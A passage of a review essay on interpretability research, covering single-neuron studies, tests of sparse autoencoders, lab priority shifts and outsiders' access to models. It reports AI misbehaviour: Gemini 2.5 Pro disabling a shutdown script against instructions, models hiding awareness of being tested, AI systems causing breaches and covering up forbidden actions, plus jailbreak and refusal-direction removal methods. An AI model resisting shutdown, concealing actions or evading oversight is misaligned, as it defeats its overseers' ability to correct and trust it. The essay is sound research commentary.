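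Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, in which a matrix has already mixed the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs with a better estimate of each neuron's importance, based partly on layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique later used to produce the R-lens. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

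They also repeated Anthropic's experiment in which a model names the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons handled individual steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer. Because these neurons are part of the model itself, the circuit has none of the reconstruction error that SAEs and transcoders introduce.

A small circuit can still be hard to read, because each of its 200 neurons could have several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026), published in the same month as the Transluce paper, assumed that many neurons do. It used AI agents to split a neuron's behaviour into components and describe each one, and its descriptions predicted activity better than single-pass methods on three open models. Researchers were therefore returning to neurons before they were convinced that each neuron has a single meaning.

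### Goodfire's case against superposition

Cammarata's essay went further, arguing that the field had misread its founding evidence, some of which was Cammarata's own. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with a similar structure.

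The essay's main experiment tests whether neurons become unreadable when a network has too few of them. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed for other reasons, keeping the size and training data the same. In that version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons cannot explain the difference, because the number of neurons hardly changed. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but their neurons did not combine unrelated concepts.

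Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect more things through a series of related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for one image model, but weaker evidence that superposition is rare in language models. However, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had pointed out in 2024 that unreadable neurons don't prove superposition. Anthropic's one-neuron example from 2023 had already shown that training can favour a neuron with two meanings even without superposition.

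In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, including those whose job has a few minor branches. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. Cammarata added them because early readers wanted a rough number, and warns against treating them as precise.

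Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on November 10. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which routes each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the other components involved. Most neurons had only one group, or had one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect.

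Their agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which a judge model used to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easier test than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. A harder test was to remove a neuron's activity and put back activations simulated from its description. Where the neuron fired strongly, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

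### What a neuron adds to the model

On November 23, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, published a pair of posts that focused instead on what neurons contribute to the model's output. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector w, so in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) could translate that vector into words with Anthropic's Jacobian lens.

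One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". Judged by its inputs alone, it looks like a clear example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. Transluce's description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts were harder to locate, because the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons tended to represent related concepts, so a fact could be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

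The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counted poles and judged whether each had one main job, while Shone and Dunlap counted individual cases and judged what the neuron added in each. The "John" neuron could fail a strict version of Cammarata's test and pass theirs. Goodfire's 92.2% measures how much weak activity a model can do without, regardless of what the neurons mean. None of these figures can be compared directly with the 2023 scores, because the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed.

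In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons in open-weights models by their descriptions, lens readouts and the passages that activated them most strongly, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

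So a developer who has labelled examples of a problem should still train a classifier. Neurons are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find behaviour that the fine-tuning had hidden. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it.

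### Objections to the neuron studies

The most detailed challenge came from outside both companies. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted on November 28, a pseudonymous group called inneratom-ai tested Goodfire's sparsity result on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, as Goodfire's argument would suggest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each one has a clear meaning, nobody can read 286,000 neurons for each token without heavy automation.

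The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% depended on leaving out the shared expert, a block that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens among experts. The group has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model or tested the 90% estimate, so its results limit the claim about sparsity but don't settle whether each neuron has a single function.

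Another objection concerns the text researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, posted on November 14 by testingthewaters, argues that a theory of neurons has to work on unfamiliar inputs, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. This matters for safety because dangerous behaviour may appear only on text unlike anything in the sample. The post adds that nobody outside the labs knows whether the results apply to models with undisclosed designs.

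Some researchers accept much of Goodfire's evidence about neurons without rejecting superposition. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition is likely in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. The basic experiment by Elhage and colleagues fits this view, because its network compressed many features into a plain vector that resembles a residual stream more than a row of neurons. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need SAEs or lenses for the residual stream.

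### Did the Anthropic posts respond to Goodfire?

Shone and Dunlap published 13 days after Goodfire, but their citations do not suggest that they were answering Goodfire's study. When they set out the three objections to neurons that they meant to answer, they cite a dozen earlier papers, none of them Goodfire's 2026 work. Among outside groups, they relied most clearly on Transluce, using its 2024 descriptions and the model it had described.

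The two projects most likely ran in parallel. Thirteen days is very little time to produce two posts with this many experiments, and Shone and Dunlap relied on a lens that Anthropic had released in July. Cammarata's essay had been public for longer, so it could have influenced the framing or timing of the posts. Ruling that out would require dated project plans or a statement from the two researchers.

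Goodfire's influences are easier to establish. Tigges and colleagues say they are continuing a line of research that began in 2021 and includes Arora and Wu's work at Transluce, which they date to 2025. Arora and Wu's paper was submitted on January 30, 2026, but inneratom-ai also dates the work to 2025, placing it in November, almost a year before Cammarata's essay.

### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

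At least one frontier lab, OpenAI, paid close attention. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken several times with Goodfire. At the time of those conversations, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer. According to *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, a newsletter from the same outlet, the two companies discussed an acquisition or a partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

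A possible price of more than $5 billion shows that OpenAI thought it might need what Goodfire had, but research on neurons may not have been the main reason. Goodfire has other research and products, and after the breaches OpenAI urgently needed people who could explain a model's behaviour. Altman's interest is also not evidence that Cammarata is right.

### Who led the return?

Researchers outside the frontier labs led the return to studying single neurons, and Transluce has a stronger case than Goodfire for having started it. Transluce described every neuron in a modern model in 2024 and traced circuits through neurons about a year later. Goodfire then drew far more attention to the subject and made the boldest claim about it. Academics had kept studying neurons throughout, and the labs supplied many of the tools, including OpenAI's method for describing neurons and Anthropic's lens.

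Goodfire's independence is disputable, because Anthropic is one of its backers and Cammarata first worked on these questions at OpenAI. The answer would be the same without Goodfire, because Arora and colleagues list only Transluce and Stanford as affiliations, and their work came before both Goodfire's study and the Anthropic posts.

It is less clear that the labs have followed. Shone worked on the posts as a fellow, but Dunlap is listed simply under Anthropic, so the posts are some evidence of interest among the company's own researchers. But two posts about open-weights models do not show that Anthropic has changed course. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had spent the past year moving away from fully decomposing models and towards research that could help with safety within 18 months. The reasons included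 that models were doing more reasoning without writing it down and that there were a growing number of incidents to investigate, neither of which depends on whether neurons are readable. The known evidence that OpenAI has followed is Altman's interest and the talks with Goodfire. If OpenAI buys Goodfire, Cammarata will be back at the lab where the 1.7% figure came from, and any further work on neurons there will count as lab research.

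## Do labs change course because of outside criticism?

Outsiders can also influence a lab by showing that something it already does isn't working. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best case to examine. Between January and March 2025, several groups, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether SAEs are useful and mostly found that simpler methods did at least as well. DeepMind then cut back its SAE research. Later, DeepMind and then Anthropic announced that they had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Outside tests contributed to DeepMind's decision about SAEs, but the two larger changes are harder to trace to outside critics.

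### The outside tests

Researchers had usually judged an SAE by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations from a few features, and by how well a language model could describe those features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bristol, tested whether these measures can distinguish a trained model from one that has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with the parameters replaced by random numbers.

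Each feature's score measured how accurately a language model, given a description of the feature, could tell whether the marked tokens in a passage activated it. Scores were similar for trained and random models, but much lower for a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

The arrows for cat, car and leg show how an untrained network can still produce readable features. Suppose an untrained layer turns every vector (a, b) into (a + b, b). Cat stays at (1, 0), car moves from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0.37, 0.87), and leg moves to (−1.37, −0.87). The three concepts still have separate directions, so an SAE can find them, although the layer has only scrambled its input. In the control, the same word no longer enters the network as the same vector each time, so it no longer has a consistent direction.

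The SAEs did find different features in trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in later layers. Bricken and colleagues had a similar result in 2023, when they found few interpretable features besides single-token ones in a model with shuffled weights. So the Bristol result is stronger evidence against the automated scores than against SAEs, though much of the case for SAEs relied on such scores.

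Two other groups tested whether SAEs help with practical tasks. Wu and colleagues at Stanford built AxBench, which compares methods for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 models. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe its design in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026). For each of 500 concepts, Wu's team generated texts with and without the concept and tested how well each method could tell them apart. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including logistic regression on the model's activations and prompting a language model.

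In the steering tests, a method might have to make the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge when a user asks where to go today. A language model judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant to the question and about the target concept. Increasing the most relevant SAE feature worked less well than fine-tuning the model or putting the instruction in the prompt. Developers train models to follow instructions, so prompting is hard to beat on this task, though less so in the safety tests described earlier.

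In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues focused on detection. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations and another on an SAE's features. They also made the tasks harder by supplying few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, since an SAE's ready-made concepts should help most when the data are poor. The SAE probes still did not consistently outperform the activation probes.

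*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the paper's results as "substantially more negative" than those the team had posted a few months earlier. Promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the team found a strong enough baseline, meaning a simpler method to compare against. The team had wanted SAEs to succeed, which makes it less likely that it rigged the comparison against SAEs.

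### Google DeepMind's own negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar test on a problem closer to AI safety. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The difficult part was recognising harmful requests whose disguises were not in the probe's training data.

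An ordinary linear probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A sparse SAE probe does the same with only a few SAE features. The team expected this restriction to help. In an early version of the training data, for instance, only the harmless prompts contained questions. A probe that can use every activation might learn that a question mark means "harmless" and then approve a harmful question, a mistake that a probe limited to a feature for dangerous requests could not make.

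The researchers trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts for a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with new jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous sentence in capital letters. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

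The linear probe scored more than 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but noticeably worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Another comparison suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the original SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, the score fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. The loss therefore mattered mostly on new prompts, where the team had hoped SAEs would be strongest.

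SAEs did help the team discover the problem with question marks, which activated one of the SAE features that best separated the two groups. The team then cleaned the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison somewhat understates the SAE's contribution. However, Kantamneni's team had found that researchers could spot such flaws without an SAE by looking at the text that most strongly activates a linear probe.

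A reader of the DeepMind post objected that the test favours the linear probe by design, because the probe learned from people's labels of harmful intent. The SAE might have found the model's own, slightly different concept, which would be more useful for predicting what the model will do. The reader proposed a fairer test, which is to predict whether the model will refuse from its activations partway through a prompt. The objection also applies to AxBench and the 113 tasks, since both begin with concepts that people chose. It doesn't make SAEs any better at detecting harmful requests, but it does make these tests weaker evidence about whether SAEs reveal how a model thinks.

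### Did the outside tests change DeepMind's mind?

DeepMind's team announced in the same post that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues attribute this decision to the studies by Kantamneni's and Wu's teams. In the post, Smith and colleagues also point to their own results, which they call "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They cite three parallel projects with negative results: Kantamneni's on probing, Wu's on steering, and one by Farrell and colleagues on making models forget knowledge. The Bristol study is not among the three.

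The first version of Kantamneni's paper is dated February 23, 2025, about a month before DeepMind's post, which cites it. But two DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-wrote both the paper and the post, so DeepMind did not have to wait for an outside critic to publish that result. Josh Engels, who also co-wrote the paper, co-wrote DeepMind's announcement that December. AxBench is a better example of outside evidence that DeepMind took into account.

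The outside tests don't explain why the team began to question SAEs, because its doubts came before these results. It ran its own test because it had invested heavily in SAEs without a clear way to tell how well they worked. The outside tests probably helped the team decide faster and with more confidence, by suggesting that the failure was not limited to one task. By the team's own account, they may have been necessary for the decision.

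More general criticism seems to have had less effect. A long-standing sceptic left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems in 2021, yet DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In a comment under DeepMind's later announcement, the sceptic called the outcome entirely foreseeable. A general argument that interpretability will fail gives a team little reason to drop a particular method, whereas a comparison with a linear probe gives it a result to check and a tool that needs less compute.

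### DeepMind's move to pragmatic interpretability

On December 1, 2025, DeepMind's team announced a broader change, from reverse-engineering whole networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers start with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI. They look for a "proxy task", a version of the problem they can measure on today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

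Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team explained this behaviour without examining the model's activations. They read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

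The change had been under way for some time. In an interview earlier in 2025, Nanda told Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. In the December post, the team said it changed course because progress had been disappointing and there were better problems to study. It attributed its slow progress with SAEs to its choice of measurements. It had spent months reducing reconstruction error without knowing how much error was acceptable, and thought it had learned far more from practical tasks.

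The DeepMind team thanks people who had made its points earlier and influenced its thinking, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, whom it elsewhere describes as outside the AI companies. This is better evidence of influence than an ordinary citation, because the team could easily have presented the ideas as its own. But the list also includes Sam Marks and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and the team is most grateful to Rohin Shah, a DeepMind colleague, for "being right about many of these points well before we were".

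The post's main example also came from another lab, Anthropic, which steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against its awareness of being tested. This raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to about 8%. The most effective steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. DeepMind's researchers say that a year earlier they would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

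So outsiders helped to persuade DeepMind, along with its own failures, its staff and Anthropic's success. The team denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to choose its research. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the denial is plausible because Shlegeris, Casper and Steinhardt had argued for a similar approach without any such pressure.

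### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic made its announcement a year later, on December 3, 2026. Lindsey prioritizes the needs that arise in running a frontier lab. Anthropic has to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how new training will affect a model's character.

One of these needs is for tools that read a model's activations, because newer models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Developers often look for bad intentions by reading a model's written reasoning, which is easy and requires no interpretability, but this misses thinking that happens only in the activations. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

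Real incidents create another need. Lindsey mentions AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and trying to cover up forbidden actions. To find the cause of such behaviour, investigators may need to know what the model was representing when it acted. Outsiders can study similar behaviour in open models, but the company has the model that caused the incident and its training records.

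These reasons would apply even if nobody had published a negative result about SAEs. The earlier tests may still have made the change easier by weakening confidence in the main tool for breaking models into features. But Anthropic's evidence on SAEs was less discouraging than DeepMind's. According to Smith and colleagues, Anthropic researchers had found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology.

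DeepMind might also have influenced Anthropic, since Lindsey dates the shift to the past year, which began around the time of DeepMind's announcement. But Anthropic's influence on DeepMind is easier to see. Lindsey's small team had done the Sonnet 4.5 work by September 2025, and DeepMind then used it as a model for its own approach. Lindsey told DeepMind's researchers that the team explored freely and found objective tasks useful mainly as a final check, whereas DeepMind wanted most projects to look for such a task from the start or after about two weeks.

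One of the people who had tested SAEs helped to develop the newer tools. Subhash Kantamneni had joined Anthropic by May 2026 and was the corresponding author when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced an alternative. An SAE compresses an activation into a list of feature strengths and rebuilds it from them. A natural language autoencoder uses ordinary text instead:

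activation → written explanation → reconstructed activation

One copy of the model writes an explanation of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the explanations revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Training does not directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

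Anthropic gained a researcher who had spent months finding out where SAEs fail, a kind of influence that citations don't show well. But this doesn't show that Kantamneni's earlier paper caused the project. Anthropic had been working on several ways to read activations, and by then many people hoped to find something better than SAEs.

Anthropic has changed its emphasis, but some of its researchers are still pursuing the original goal. In June 2026, Anthropic published a fellowship project on a new kind of SAE. In August, Nicholas Turner and colleagues described the ambition to read a network like a computer program and studied one obstacle to it in a single-layer transformer.

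### Did outsiders follow DeepMind?

DeepMind called on researchers in industry and academia to join it in its new approach, and argued that simple methods are especially helpful to people with less computing power. Nanda repeated the case the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team also discouraged a common kind of outside project by saying it would hold work on toy models and very small language models, such as GPT-2 Small, to a higher standard.

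At the time, more people were working on the older goal, reverse engineering. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey published that December, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. The categories overlap, since Lee Sharkey is listed under both, and the survey came out too soon to measure any response to DeepMind. A later count using the same categories could show whether researchers moved.

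The public responses are the best available evidence, and they are divided. Some people welcomed the change. One commenter thought that solving a series of proxy tasks particularly suited a large lab, which has the resources to take on several, but did not think it a bad approach elsewhere.

Other responses defended the older aim. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared four days after DeepMind's post and linked to it. A January 2026 post also linked to DeepMind's and offered readers uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, even less like frontier models than the small models DeepMind had advised against. Later that year, Goodfire's neuron research revived the hope of understanding networks directly, and Cammarata wrote that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability might be far better than he had feared.

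The main argument against DeepMind's approach, made by one commenter, is that nobody can predict the uses of the most important breakthroughs. The commenter argued that Newton could not have said in advance how mechanics would change the world, and would have achieved less by considering only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps, and that researchers can greatly reduce the risks from AI without a complete theory of intelligence.

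DeepMind's researchers accept part of the objection. They disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, but think too many people already do it because they enjoy it. The main question is whether researchers can use practical tasks to identify good ideas early. Linear probes beat SAEs in 2025, but an immature method may lose many such comparisons before it becomes useful. A team that ignores every comparison, however, has no way to know when to abandon a method.

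*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, points out that a tool that puts activations into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal, which is a real problem for natural language autoencoders. The post also argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric, with no middle ground. This is too strict, because a prediction about what a model will do can both test understanding and provide a metric. For example, the claim that a single direction controls refusal led to the prediction that erasing the direction would stop a model from refusing.

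### Who still defends SAEs?

The outside researchers who defended SAEs most directly, Peng and colleagues from Cornell and Berkeley, did so by arguing for a different use of them. They distinguish between acting on a concept that researchers already have in mind and discovering one that they don't. SAEs did poorly in tests where the concept was known in advance, but succeeded when the task was to find the concept. For example, researchers have used SAEs to find which concepts in headlines predict clicks and which concepts in congressional speeches predict the speaker's party.

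In those studies, the SAE is a tool for exploring text. It can be useful even if its features don't match the concepts a language model uses in its computations, so the doubts raised by the Bristol study matter less. DeepMind had already listed this use among the things SAEs did well. In March 2025 its team expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating mysterious behaviour, and in December it called them a powerful tool for discovery. Peng and colleagues are therefore closer to DeepMind's position than their defence of SAEs might suggest.

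The distinction explains much of the evidence, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Finding an unexpected flaw in a dataset is a kind of discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues matched the SAE's results on that task with simpler methods. Defenders of SAEs also need to compare them with strong alternatives on discovery tasks.

Anthropic's Sam Marks made a different argument for SAEs in the discussion under DeepMind's March 2025 post. Suppose researchers know that a classifier relies on gender when it shouldn't, but have no labelled data that separates gender from what they want to predict. They can't train a linear probe for gender without such data, but they can look through an SAE's features and switch off those that seem to represent gender. Marks and colleagues had shown that this could work, though Marks acknowledged that the simpler method of deleting certain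 words also did well on their example.

Researchers have kept testing whether SAEs find the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a major machine learning conference in 2026, used artificial data with known features, as Conjecture had in 2022. Three of the four modern designs it tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Conjecture's simpler autoencoder had recovered almost all the true features in a different artificial dataset, so the results are not directly comparable. The new result supports DeepMind's criticism of its own earlier work, that lower reconstruction error does not necessarily mean a better account of the model.

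## What can outsiders not study for lack of compute or model access?

The outside tests of SAEs used Pythia and Gemma 2, whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could have run the same tests on Claude or GPT-4o, because the companies keep those parameters secret. On most interpretability questions, lack of access now holds outsiders back more than lack of computing power. A small group can study the internals of a very large open model on a modest budget, but it cannot study how a lab's next model changes during training.

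### What each level of access makes answerable

Most users of a commercial model see only its text output. Researchers with the same access can find out what the model does and under which conditions, but they have to guess at the internal cause. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by reading the answers of a fine-tuned GPT-4o, but only OpenAI could examine that model's internals to look for the cause.

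Some providers also report output probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token is to come next. Researchers can then measure effects too small to change the text. For example, if rewording a prompt lowers the probability of "are" after "The parents" from 95% to 60%, the model still usually writes "are", so someone who saw only the text might miss the effect.

Output probabilities can even reveal a little about a model's internals, because they are rescaled scores from the unembedding matrix. For example, a model's final residual stream vector might have two numbers, a and b, and its three tokens might get the scores a, b and a + b. Anyone who collects many lists of scores will notice that the third is always the sum of the other two, and can conclude that the vector has only two numbers. A real model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in this vector, so a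 similar calculation can show how many numbers the vector has, but not what they mean or how the model computed them.

With downloadable weights, researchers can compute every activation, change it and see how the output changes. This lets them test explanations of a behaviour, as Arditi and colleagues did when they erased the refusal direction from 13 models. But researchers can't tell from the weights how training produced that direction. To work out when a behaviour appeared and which examples caused it, they need the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

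Companies sometimes give selected outsiders more access to a closed model. They may share its raw reasoning, the unedited text the model writes before it answers, which can show whether the model behaved well because it identified the situation as a possible test. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public report.

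A model may leave important things out of its written reasoning, and researchers then need its activations to find them. Without access to activations, Anthropic could not have seen the word "fake" in the Jacobian lens's readout during its blackmail test.

People who work inside a company can also learn how its staff trained a model, where they use it and what their monitoring covers. They can ask the engineer who changed the training whether a worrying behaviour began with that change. METR, for example, plans to work at OpenAI and look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.

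### How far open weights go

In 2023, outsiders were training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models with under half a billion parameters, and by 2026 they were fitting lenses to models with hundreds of billions.

The largest open-weights models have more than a trillion parameters. At one or two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up one to two terabytes of memory, which requires 13 to 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few university groups own that many chips, but they can rent them by the hour. Neuron studies suit models of this size because the neurons are already part of the model, whereas a full set of SAEs takes a lot of compute to train. The group inneratom-ai published its test of 23 open models only 18 days after Goodfire's study.

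Findings on open models may not carry over to closed ones. When some of Anthropic's lens results failed to replicate on Qwen, nobody without access to Claude could determine whether the discrepancy came from the model or from the replication. Outsiders can show that something happens in language models in general, but they need a lab's help to confirm it in the particular model people are worried about.

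### What fully open training adds

The non-profit research institute Ai2 publishes the weights of its Olmo models along with their data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire used this material to trace a safety problem in Olmo 3 to individual training examples.

The problem arose in preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. A dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, and nobody writes down what a model would learn from them in combination. Suppose that in 1,000 of the prompts, users ask for dangerous instructions as part of a story. If the preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses in 700 pairs, and the reverse is true in the other 300, the data push the model towards complying. The people who chose the preferred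 responses might only have been picking the better writing.

Similarly, preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to training pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested changes to the data that might fix this problem without losing the other improvements.

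Before a full training run, predictive data debugging forecasts which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or suppress. It also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. The example is silly, but a developer would want the same kind of warning about a dangerous behaviour that its tests didn't cover.

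With weights alone, Goodfire could have found the increase in compliance and perhaps a direction associated with it. Because the whole training process was public, its researchers could change one part of it and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints. That comparison gives much stronger evidence about causes than a correlation between the data and the finished model.

Ai2 has an interest in showing that its openness is useful, and the faults in its dataset are weak evidence of what is in a frontier lab's dataset. The method transfers more easily than the findings. By November, Goodfire had agreed to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. OpenAI has not said that the Olmo work was the reason, but Goodfire had already practised much the same task on material that anyone could use.

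### Compute and shared facilities

Some of the most influential outside work, such as the 2023 SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues and the tuned lens, needed very little compute. Costs rise quickly when researchers try to describe everything in a model. Transluce paid about 4.6 cents for each Llama neuron it described. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, judging by inneratom-ai's figures, so describing them all at that price would cost about $61,000. A non-profit can afford that, but a doctoral student probably can't. Models that divide their neurons among many experts can have far more neurons to describe.

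Shared facilities spread the cost of hardware, and they could also open closed models to outsiders. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research facility that Bau directs. Researchers send code to the machines that hold the model instead of downloading the model. For example, a program might run a prompt, add a steering vector at layer 20 and return the new probabilities. The model's owner keeps the parameters, and can monitor the code and limit how much data leaves the system.

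This would let outsiders run most interpretability experiments on a model such as Claude without being able to copy it. The main obstacle is that the company has to agree. Bau and colleagues complained in March 2025 that research on the internals of reasoning models had centred on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They considered OpenAI's reasoning models better, but OpenAI gave researchers no access to those models' internals. OpenAI released open-weights reasoning models later that year, though it kept its strongest ones closed.

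Bau's co-authors include founders of Goodfire and Transluce, and they ask the US government in their paper to fund facilities like NDIF, so they had something to gain. But the effect they complain about is real. When a lab closes its models, outsiders study the models they can open, and the design choices of the companies that released those models then shape what the field learns.

AI agents ease the shortage of skilled people's time, as they did for Bakouch. But every experiment still needs chips, so an agent that runs ten times as many experiments uses up a fixed compute budget ten times as fast. The labs have the same agents and many more chips. Agents therefore probably narrow the gap between outsiders and labs for small studies of open models, where labour was the main constraint, and may widen it for studies that need a lot of compute. They don't give outsiders access to parameters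 or training records that a company keeps secret.

### What still needs a lab

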